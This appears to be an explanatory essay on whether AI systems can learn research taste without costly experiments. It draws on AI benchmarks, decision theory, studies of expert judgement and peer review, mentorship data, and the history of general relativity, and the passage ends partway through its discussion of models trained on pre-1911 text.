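# Whether AI research taste can develop without costly real-world experiments

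## What is research taste, and what would it mean to learn it cheaply?

Research taste is the judgment researchers use to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results when no rule gives the answer. It partly explains why one scientist's projects tend to work out while those of an equally clever scientist do not. Scientists have long used the phrase, but researchers began trying to measure taste in the mid-2020s, once AI systems had taken over much of the other work of AI research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, and that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The company said people still had an advantage, for now, in picking the problems that matter, knowing which results to believe and recognising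 when to give up on an approach.

People acquire this judgment slowly, mostly by doing research and finding out months later how it went. An AI system might have to learn the same way, from results that take money, time, equipment or computing power to produce. Or it might learn most of what it needs with fewer resources, from the written record, its own predictions, simulations and small tests.

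Forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, depend on whether AI can learn research taste without large experiments. Computing power for experiments is scarce, and a researcher who picks better experiments gets more out of it. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of AI research taste, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) note that the speed of takeoff in one forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, is highly sensitive to how quickly taste improves as AI systems grow. Taste can improve at the pace of software if it doesn't require large experiments, but otherwise it improves only as fast as someone can pay for them and complete them. The answer also matters for oversight, because setting the direction is becoming the main thing people still do in automated research. A system that learned taste from text could take over that role with little outward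 sign, whereas one that needed large experiments would also need chips, materials and machines, which an overseer can count.

### The parts of research taste

Writers divide research taste differently. Jaffe and Sherburn name three abilities: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an early attempt to measure taste in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing what to pursue) from tactical taste (choosing how to pursue it). It counts noticing that an anomaly deserves a closer look as strategic. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) adds the choice of what to read. These schemes mostly agree in separating problem selection, or deciding which questions are worth working on, from everything that follows once the question is fixed. The second part is called experimental taste, and it covers both designing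 experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

A sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published shows where problem selection ends and experiment design and interpretation begin. The researcher gets a pool of about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible in all nine. Problem selection happened earlier, when somebody decided that this was worth finding out. In the sample exchange, the researcher's design starts with an equal share for each language and no filtering, which provides a baseline for every later result, though the run may look wasteful. When a filtered selection then scores slightly better, the researcher has to interpret the result by judging whether the filter or noise caused the improvement.

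The two parts differ in how quickly mistakes become clear. A flaw in an experiment's design often shows within hours or days, but researchers can spend a year on a badly chosen problem before they are sure it was a bad choice. Experimental taste is therefore more likely to be learnable without much time or expense, but evidence about it may not apply to problem selection. Mahajan and colleagues list the relation between tactical and strategic taste among their open questions. If skill at one brings skill at the other, a system could learn to choose good problems by practising on quick experiments. Otherwise, it would still have to learn problem selection from slow feedback.

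A second distinction, independent of the first, is between the ability to have good ideas and the ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. The benchmarks test these abilities separately. Zhong and colleagues have AI agents write proposals from literature that stops at the end of 2025, then compare the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ask models which of two AI safety proposals is better.

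Simple arithmetic suggests that good judgment matters more when AI systems can produce proposals by the thousand. A judge's predictive validity is the correlation between the judge's ratings and what the full experiment would show. If ratings and true quality both follow a bell curve, the top-rated of *n* proposals beats the average proposal, on average, by the predictive validity times the expected maximum of *n* random draws. That maximum is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 proposals and about 0.85 for three. A judge with a predictive validity of 0.2 choosing among 100 proposals therefore gains about half a standard deviation, no more than a judge with 0.6 choosing among three.

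### Taste as a feel for the value of information

Oliver Sourbut, who has written on exploration in AI, includes taste in a wider account of what makes research productive, which has three factors. Throughput is how many experiments a researcher or laboratory runs and how fast the data come in. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight they get from a given observation. Exploration quality is how informative their chosen experiments are. The three can partly substitute for one another, so a laboratory with poor judgment and many robots may still learn a lot.

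Exploration quality in turn depends on planning and taste, according to Sourbut. Planning means thinking through what an experiment might show before running it, and it improves with speed and reasoning ability. Taste is a learned feel for which experiments will yield valuable information. Planning requires taste, because a researcher who cannot tell a promising design from a dull one has nothing to refine. Sourbut tentatively suspects that extra thinking time brings sharply diminishing returns until new results arrive. Some habits of exploration, such as open-mindedness, transfer between fields, but a feel for what is informative is mostly specific to one field and becomes less useful as that field advances.

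"Value of information" has an exact meaning in decision theory. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey of the mathematics, traces the approach to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956 and to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961. A researcher scores each possible experiment by its expected usefulness, averaged over everything still uncertain, including what the experiment will find. When the purpose is to make a decision, the score is the expected payoff of the best decision after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of the best decision available now:

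$$\text{value}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid y]\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

Here *e* is the experiment, *y* its result, *a* the action the researcher can take, *θ* the unknown truth and *u* the payoff. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the corresponding stopping rule, which is to end a trial once enrolling more patients is worth less than it costs.

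Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to build a new training method into its next large model. Its researchers think there is a 30% chance that the method works at full scale. Adopting it would gain the laboratory $10 million if it works and lose $5 million if it fails, while dropping it would cost nothing. Without further evidence, the expected value of adopting it is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 million dollars, so the laboratory should drop it.

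Before deciding, the laboratory could run a full-scale trial for 2 million, which is always right. The method has a 30% chance of working and would then gain the laboratory 10 million, so the information is worth 3 million. A small trial would cost 0.2 million and be right 80% of the time. It would be positive in 38% of cases, made up of 24% in which the method works and 14% in which it does not. Adopting the method after a positive result is worth 0.24 × 10 − 0.14 × 5 = 1.7 million, and after a negative result the laboratory drops the idea as before. The table shows both trials and two less accurate versions of the small one.

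| Experiment | Value of information (million dollars) | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale trial | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Small trial, right 80% of the time | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Small trial, right 60% of the time | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Small trial, right 53% of the time | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

If the small trial is 80% accurate, it is the better buy, and the laboratory should not go on to the full-scale trial afterwards. A positive result from the small trial raises the chance that the method works to 63%, and the full-scale trial would then be worth about 1.8 million, which is less than its price. After a negative result, it would be worth even less.

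But the small trial beats the full-scale one only if it is right more than about 72% of the time, and the laboratory can't learn from the formula whether it is. The obvious source for both the small trial's accuracy and the 30% is a history of ideas that people tried at both scales. An experienced researcher has absorbed some of that history and supplies rough versions of both numbers without writing them down, which is one way to read Sourbut's account of taste. The question of whether taste can be learned cheaply can then be framed as whether a system can get both numbers right without paying for the large trials.

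The example also shows a limit of the theory. When the aim is to know more, with no decision attached, Lindley proposed scoring an experiment by the information it is expected to add, in the sense of information theory. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes the best experiment as the one that maximises this quantity. By that measure the full-scale trial yields 0.88 bits and the 80% trial 0.24 bits. Even the 53% trial yields a little, although none of its possible results would change what the laboratory does. An experiment can therefore be worth running by one score and not by the other, and choosing between the scores takes judgment. The decision-based formula also takes payoffs as given, but in basic research nobody can say in advance what they are, so it fits experimental taste much better than it fits the choice of problems.

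### The strong and the weak claim

The claim that AI can develop research taste cheaply has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a system can reach the judgment of an expert in a field by reading, studying existing results, predicting and simulating, without anyone running new experiments or taking new real-world measurements for it. In the weak form, a few experiments or cheap ones are enough, such as many small tests with an occasional full-scale check.

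Neither form implies that AI could make discoveries without experiments. A system might learn from books which experiments are worth running and still have to run them. Sourbut argues that even the world's best reasoner, with everyone else's combined general knowledge, could not skip experiments when the facts are unknown. Sourbut allows that the experience behind taste can be second-hand, from textbooks or interviews with experts, but expects the boost from absorbing all of them to be limited and does not know how limited.

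Anthropic also leaves the question open. Taste might be something AI systems fail at for a while and then get good at, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Or more computing power and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The company argues that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good taste, because people could spend their time setting the direction while Claude did the rest.

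The possible sources of feedback, roughly from cheapest to dearest, are these:

1. Text. Papers, textbooks, laboratory notes and interviews cost very little to read. Published papers mostly report what worked, however. Mahajan and colleagues, who asked models to guess which published papers would gather citations fastest, concede that their test probably cannot show whether a model knows when an idea will fail.
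2. Archives of past results. These record what people tried and what came of it, ideally including the failures. Jaffe and Sherburn put together 1,173 AI experiments with their scores, some proposed by people and some by models. With such a collection a system can guess a result and find out at once how far off it was.
3. Prediction. Here the system forecasts an experiment that nobody has run and acts on the forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn observe that a researcher who can do this accurately saves computing time for the experiments whose outcome is in doubt. A forecast brings in no new facts, though, and unless someone checks a few of them a confident error can persist.
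4. Simulation. The system runs experiments in a world made of software. A document from ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes an AI scientist called Albert that has to discover the hidden rules of five virtual worlds, in subjects from chemistry to ecology, where the laws of nature differ from those on Earth. That can exercise the habits of good exploration. It cannot teach Albert any real chemistry, and the document is explicit that the worlds are not wet labs.
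5. Small tests. These are real experiments at reduced scale, and the risk is that the result does not survive enlargement. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, where two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of production size.
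6. Full experiments. A large training run or a clinical trial answers the question that the researcher actually asked, at a price that allows only a few of them.

The order is approximate, since a detailed simulation can cost more than a morning at the bench. Expert opinion has no fixed place in it. Baig and colleagues score models by how often they agree with experienced safety researchers, which takes some hours of the researchers' time but no experiments. Each rating summarizes the results the rater has seen over a career, including mistakes, so its value for teaching taste depends on how well the rater learned from those results.

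## How do human experts learn to judge well?

For decades, psychologists disagreed about whether experience makes people good judges. Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess players in the 1940s, found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board. But in 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' forecasts of outcomes such as academic success and reoffending with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the professionals had.

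Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the disagreement to the kinds of expert each side studied. Researchers on decision making had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive psychologists had mostly studied fields like physics, where the things being judged stay the same. Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic about expert intuition, and Gary Klein, an admirer of it, later spent several years trying to identify where they differed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they ended up agreeing on most points, including the conditions under which experience produces skill.

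### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein start from Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is falling ill does much the same thing as a child who recognises a dog. On this account, skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. It also requires a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and unequivocal feedback.

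Fire commanders, whom Klein studied, meet both conditions fairly well. A building shows signs before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether it did. The commanders usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out to look for problems, and then used it or adjusted it. Klein's team had expected them to compare two plans. People who pick individual shares don't meet the regularity condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be in the price. Chance alone does not rule out skill, since a good poker player loses plenty of hands but the better bets still pay more often.

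People cannot tell from how confident they feel whether they have met the conditions for expertise. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain after learning this. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people evaluating a judgment should look at the environment and the judge's history in it, and ignore how confident the judge feels. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

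Shanteau reviewed the evidence and sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. The good performers included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants and grain inspectors. The poor performers included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions.

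Physicists and mathematicians are on the list of experts who judge well, but a physicist can be excellent at physics problems and poor at guessing which line of research will prove fruitful in ten years. Choosing among projects seems closer to the work of an admissions officer, who reads a file and predicts how something complicated will turn out years later. Research taste is probably fractionated too, and a scientist's skill at the bench is weak evidence of skill at choosing what to work on.

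### Research as a place to learn

People can learn the wrong lesson even when their environment is regular and gives them feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. The paper's opening example is a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid very early. The physician felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease, without washing between patients. The predictions were always right because the examinations spread typhoid.

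Their main illustration is a manager who hires people by test score and wants to know how well the test works. If the manager hires only applicants who score above 10, nobody sees how the others would have performed. A larger sample may not help, because it would still include only people who scored above 10. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, the manager credits the test for success that is partly due to the mentoring.

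Research has the same structure. A lab head who picks one of five project ideas sees how that one turns out, but sees results from the other four only if a rival pursues them. The chosen project also gets the money and the best students, so it may succeed for reasons unrelated to the idea. Hogarth and colleagues also describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people drop an option after an early bad experience and so never gather the evidence that would correct their opinion of it. A scientist whose first attempt at a method fails for a trivial reason may avoid that method for decades.

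Learning is also slow in research even where the feedback is honest. Scientists find out whether a project was worth choosing only years later, by which time they have changed many other things. These results are few, and they are noisy because a good idea can fail through bad luck and a mediocre one can succeed because it is fashionable. The field also changes as researchers answer the easy questions in an area, so a scientist's sense of which questions are easy goes out of date. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, such a change is harmless only if people can infer its pattern from past experience, as they can with the seasons.

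Most of these difficulties shrink inside a project, where feedback is quick and chemists can run the version they didn't choose the next day. Experimental taste therefore develops in a fairly kind environment, and problem selection in a fairly wicked one. We would expect scientists to judge routine experimental matters well, but to do much worse at predicting which proposals will turn out to be valuable.

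### How well scientists judge proposals

Most of the evidence comes from peer review, because it makes scientists write down their judgments. The easiest thing to measure is how often reviewers agree. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts, in which two or more reviewers independently assessed the same paper. The average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17. If two reviewers each accept half of the papers they see, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree about 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

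Another measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts. It averaged 0.34, or 0.23 when large studies get more weight. Bornmann and colleagues found that studies with more manuscripts reported less agreement, and they consider the high figures less credible.

Low agreement between reviewers limits how well their ratings can predict outcomes. Under the standard assumptions of test theory, a rating cannot correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. For intraclass correlations of 0.23 and 0.34, the maximum correlations are about 0.48 and 0.58. A single reviewer might do much worse, since reviewers who agree can be making the same mistakes.

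Judging grant applications is closer to research taste, because reviewers assess the work before it exists. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the scores of the three to five reviewers who typically read an application raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. An earlier literature review, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, reports single-reviewer figures close to 0.2 from several other studies, and much better agreement from two.

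Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that reviewers whom funders chose for their knowledge of the subject would disagree less than general panel members, but these reviewers disagreed about 15% more. Panels with more young reviewers did not disagree more than others in the main analysis. Hesselberg and colleagues cite some earlier studies that found frequent reviewers more reliable, but Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, cite others in which career stage and editorial experience made no difference. Some disagreement is also useful, because two specialists may see different flaws in the same plan, and a panel that always agreed might have too narrow a view.

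Agreement is necessary, but it matters more whether the scores predict what the projects produce. The largest body of data comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose panels give each application a percentile score (lower is better). Two economists analysed 137,215 NIH research grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. Among applicants with similar publication records, career stages and institutions, a score worse by one standard deviation, about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The link was somewhat stronger for papers that became the most cited in their year. The panels evidently found information in the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

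Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant that later ranked in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could select the best fifth of applications and hold a lottery among them.

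The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions do. In the full data, the average grant collected 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop from that average is less than a tenth of the standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08. Fang and colleagues' result for the top-scoring grants works out to about 0.09. A correlation of that size helps an agency that makes thousands of awards, but it is almost no help in choosing between two good proposals.

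Both figures probably understate how well panels can judge, because both analyses include only grants that NIH funded. Reviewers may be good at rejecting hopeless applications, and Fang and colleagues accept that they can spot serious flaws. But rejected applications leave no papers to count, so we can't tell from these data how well reviewers screen them out. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value, and a panel that deliberately funded unfashionable work would look worse by that measure.

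### How well scientists predict results

Forecasting the result of one experiment should be easier than forecasting the value of a whole project, since the question is narrow and the answer is a number. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) ran an experiment in which people pressed buttons under various payment schemes and psychological nudges, and asked academics to predict how hard participants would work in 15 of the conditions. The academics first saw the results of three other conditions, which showed how strongly effort responded to pay. Of the 314 experts contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts, according to a summary on the economics website VoxEU.

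The average of all the experts' forecasts came close to the real results and beat 96% of the individual experts. Individual errors were large but went in different directions, so they mostly cancelled. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with similar settings did not correlate with accuracy. The experts as a group did better than non-experts at predicting the level of effort, but no better at ranking the conditions by effectiveness. Knowing roughly how large effects tend to be is useful for choosing experiments, but the ranking often matters more, because a researcher with money for one study needs to know which candidate is best.

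Combining experts' judgments does not always make them accurate. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 45 pairs of ideas in language research, in which five specialists on each topic judged which idea in a pair had worked better in practice. Their majority vote was correct 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%. Counting only the best performer on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the score to 60%. This isn't evidence of skill, because the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would average about 69%.

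Scientists seem to know which results they can predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test based on experiments from the natural sciences, specialists predicted about 20% of outcomes correctly. They scored 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment and 80% on those they considered feasible. This seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, but they make an exception for professions with standard methods and clear feedback. They note that weather forecasters and engineers tend to know the limits of their competence. Bench scientists get clear feedback on single experiments, so they may have learned their limits too.

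### Can one person hand judgment to another?

Slow feedback would severely limit scientists if they could learn only from their own results. In the 1950s and 1960s, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that much of a scientist's skill is tacit, a view he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". He thought apprentices learn the art of research from a master's example because nobody can write it down as a set of rules.

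In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new device called the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built a working one, though such contact was not always enough. The builders often did not know which details of their own design mattered. After nuclear testing stopped, weapons designers feared losing similar knowledge.

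Collins's case shows that a paper can leave out what a reader needs, but it concerns the skill of making an apparatus work. A learner with the right contacts soon finds out whether they have acquired that skill, because a laser either fires or doesn't, while someone learning to choose problems gets no such signal.

Tacit knowledge can also be made explicit. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents in detail and compiled a list of the cues they used. Some of these cues were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. After confirming the cues with nurses at a second hospital, the researchers wrote a course for newcomers that spread widely.

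The new nurses did not have to watch as many babies fall ill as their teachers had. But the method depended on a great deal of earlier experience and on blood tests that showed when the experienced nurses had been right. It would be much harder to draw up such a list for problem selection, because no test shows which of two distinguished scientists has better taste. Interviewers could record both scientists' habits but could not tell which ones to teach.

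The careers of Nobel laureates offer some indirect evidence that scientists can learn taste from their mentors. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman reported in *Scientific Elite* (1977) that 48 of the 92 laureates who had done their winning research in the United States by 1972 had worked under older laureates as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators. Many said they had gained a standard of work and a sense of which problems were important, more than a body of facts. But the same pattern could appear even if the older laureates taught nothing, because eminent scientists can choose among the best students and ambitious students seek them out. Older laureates can also supply equipment, introductions and nominations.

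Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi tried to separate these explanations in a 2020 study of nearly 40,000 scientists and their mentors. They matched mentors who had similar records and reputations at the time, one of whom later won a major prize, and compared their students. The students could not have chosen a mentor because of a prize the mentor had not yet won. The future winners' students were two to four times as likely as the matched students to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. Those who did best worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor.

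That last finding fits the idea that mentors pass on a way of choosing topics, and it is hard to explain if they pass on only a promising topic. But the comparison does not rule out selection, because a scientist capable of prize-winning work may also be better at spotting talent that does not yet show in a record. A student whose former mentor wins a prize also gains a powerful supporter at a useful moment. Randomly assigning students to mentors would settle the question, but scientists are not trained that way. Most likely, mentors do pass on some judgment, though how much is unknown, and selection also accounts for a good deal of the pattern.

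An apprentice may gain a kind of experience from a master that requires fewer real-world trials. Kahneman and Klein add that the fire commanders had probably imagined many more fires than they had fought, through years of thinking and talking about the work. They also point out that weaker grandmasters could see that a move by Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov was right once someone led them through it, although they could not have found it alone. A student who hears every week why a supervisor is dropping one project and continuing another gets many worked examples without running the experiments, though a supervisor with bad judgment passes it on just as efficiently.

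### A rough count of the cases in a career

A few assumptions are enough to estimate how many outcomes one scientist sees. A biomedical researcher who leads a group for 35 years on five-year grants, holding one or two at a time, will have 7 to 14 grants, each representing a choice of direction. The median grant in Fang and colleagues' data supported six papers within five years, which gives about 40 to 85 published projects. If the group also runs one small, informative experiment a week, the researcher sees about 1,700 experimental results as well.

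| Kind of case | Rough number | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of research direction | 7–14 | After five years or more |
| Published projects | 40–85 | After one to several years |
| Small experiments | 1,700 | Within days or weeks |
| Other people's proposals reviewed | 20–170 | Seldom |

The range for reviewing comes from the Norwegian data, in which reviewers averaged 22 reviews each overall and 174 at one small foundation, over at most eleven years. All these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and they differ between fields. For example, a mathematician has no grants of this kind, and a particle physicist may see only two or three large experiments in a lifetime.

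A person needs more cases to learn a weaker cue. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of size *r* stands out from chance after about 4/*r*² cases. A strong cue, with a correlation of 0.5, takes about 16 cases. One with a correlation of 0.3 takes about 44, and one as weak as the link between NIH scores and citations takes about 500. By this estimate, a scientist can learn strong and moderate cues from published projects, and even quite weak ones from small experiments, but nobody could reliably learn even a strong cue from only 7 to 14 choices of direction.

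The rule is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats each outcome as a single number. A scientist who watches a project fail usually learns something about why, and that can be as informative as simply being told whether many projects succeeded or failed. The rule is too optimistic in another way, because it assumes that the learner already knows which cue to watch and remembers every case accurately.

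Some of these limits are specific to people, who have one career, forget, and give different answers to the same question on different days. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg showed how much that inconsistency reduces accuracy. He fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein also cite a later analysis of 136 comparisons between human judges and mechanical rules. The rules did better in about half of them and worse in only eight. Formulas have an advantage where cues are weak, because they can detect those cues in a large body of cases and apply them the same way every time. In one such comparison, models trained on publication records judged research ideas better than a panel of journal editors did.

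Pooled records can contain far more cases than one person could see in a career. No scientist could have noticed the connection between NIH scores and citations from their own experience, but it is clear in data on more than 100,000 grants. An AI system that learned from such data would have drawn on as many cases as thousands of scientists see in their careers.

Other limits come from the task itself, so even a system with a perfect memory would face them. The file would still contain only the projects that NIH funded. A five-year result would still take five years, unless an earlier measure can predict it. Some variation in outcomes is due to luck, which no judge can foresee. Kahneman and Klein list requirements for replacing a human judge with a formula, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. The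 last requirement is harder to meet in research than in most occupations, because each important discovery changes which problems are worth choosing next.

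## What happened in sciences that ran short of experiments?

Most scientists see few results of their own, but they work in fields where somebody is always running experiments. A few fields have gone decades without the experiments they most needed, because these were too expensive, impossible with existing instruments, or forbidden. Researchers in those fields still had to choose problems, and their choices are the closest historical test of research taste without costly experiments.

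### General relativity

Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, is the usual example of a great theory built on little data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes the evidence Einstein had. Newton's law of gravity was extremely accurate. Experiments had found that an object's resistance to acceleration and its response to gravity match to about one part in a billion, which Newton's theory treats as a coincidence. The only known discrepancy was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicts. Urbain Le Verrier reported the problem in 1859, and astronomers searched for an unknown planet to explain it.

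Einstein chose to work on gravity because two successful theories contradicted each other. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, but in special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, nothing travels faster than light. While writing a review article in 1907, he noticed that acceleration mimics gravity, so a person in a closed lift cannot tell them apart. By 1912 he had concluded from this idea that gravity bends light and slows clocks. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann then came very close to the right equations, but rejected them after wrongly concluding they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein spent two years defending a worse set before returning to the earlier approach and finishing the theory in November 1915.

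Zahavy argues that nothing in the data called for a new theory, and that a program looking for the shortest description of the observations would have kept Newton's law and added a planet. Zahavy is right that the idea didn't come from the data, but understates how much Einstein used Mercury. In December 1907 Einstein told a friend that he hoped to explain its orbit. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that the flawed equations he had then gave a shift of only 18 arcseconds. The final equations gave 43, with no constant he could have adjusted to fit the observations.

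The same old measurement counted against a rival theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, which predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift slightly backwards. Nordström's theory was simpler than Einstein's and agreed with special relativity, so a physicist who judged by elegance alone in 1914 could reasonably have preferred it. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) gives a formula that scores a theory by its fit with principles physicists already trust. General relativity scores very poorly against the principles of 1900 but well against those of 1915. Someone who had learned good taste from the physics of 1900 would probably have avoided the right answer.

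After astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919, there were few new tests of general relativity for about forty years, and most physicists moved to quantum theory. The specialists who remained often got basic questions wrong. In 1936 Einstein and Nathan Rosen submitted a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist, and a referee found the mistake. In 1939 Einstein argued that what we now call black holes could not form. That same year, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated that a collapsing star would produce one, but hardly anyone followed up their result for two decades.

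New instruments then helped revive the subject. In 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka reported measuring gravity's effect on gamma rays in a 22-metre tower at Harvard. Astronomers discovered quasars and pulsars in the same decade, and physicists detected gravitational waves directly in 2015. The instruments helped physicists settle questions that theorists had argued about for decades, but they don't explain the whole revival. The historians Alexander Blum, Roberto Lalli and Jürgen Renn date its start to the mid-1950s, before most of these results, when scattered specialists began to meet regularly and train young researchers together.

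### Could a model trained on old text find the theory?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence based on this history: train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity on its own (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

Several groups have trained models on text from before a given date, but none has come close to passing. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on pre-1900 text. Hla gave it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists, along with Einstein's lift thought experiment. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but mostly it imitated the language of old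 physics books.

These failures are weak evidence because the models are small. The models compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) have 0.34 to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the largest, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They estimate that well over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. An early cutoff therefore limits a model's general ability as well as its knowledge of physics. Talkie was also trained mainly on English, while much of the physics that Einstein read was in German.

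It is also hard to keep later documents out of a collection of old text. Talkie can name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s because some of these documents slipped into its training data. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) uses a cheaper method, which gives models a controlled set of old papers and compares the questions they propose with what astronomers went on to study. As the paper acknowledges, a modern model's training data may already include what happened next. The comparison also rewards questions for becoming popular, even though a field can spend decades on the wrong questions.

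Passing this test would be less impressive than it sounds, because Einstein had published both the lift argument and a prediction that gravity bends light by the end of 1911, so the training text could contain the central idea. Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly derive the theory if someone supplied Einstein's physical assumptions, and that the hard step is coming up with them. An examiner who asks about gravity has also already chosen the problem for the model. A better test would use a cutoff before 1907, let the model choose its own question, and count how many wrong theories it recommended as strongly as the right one.

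Some researchers doubt that a larger model would help. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that the best-known AI systems in physics predict very well but explain little, while major theories often start where data are sparse or where physicists have misread them. They think AI still cannot pose the right question or stick with a risky hypothesis long enough to test it. Zhang also reports an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned a different, wrong law for each system.

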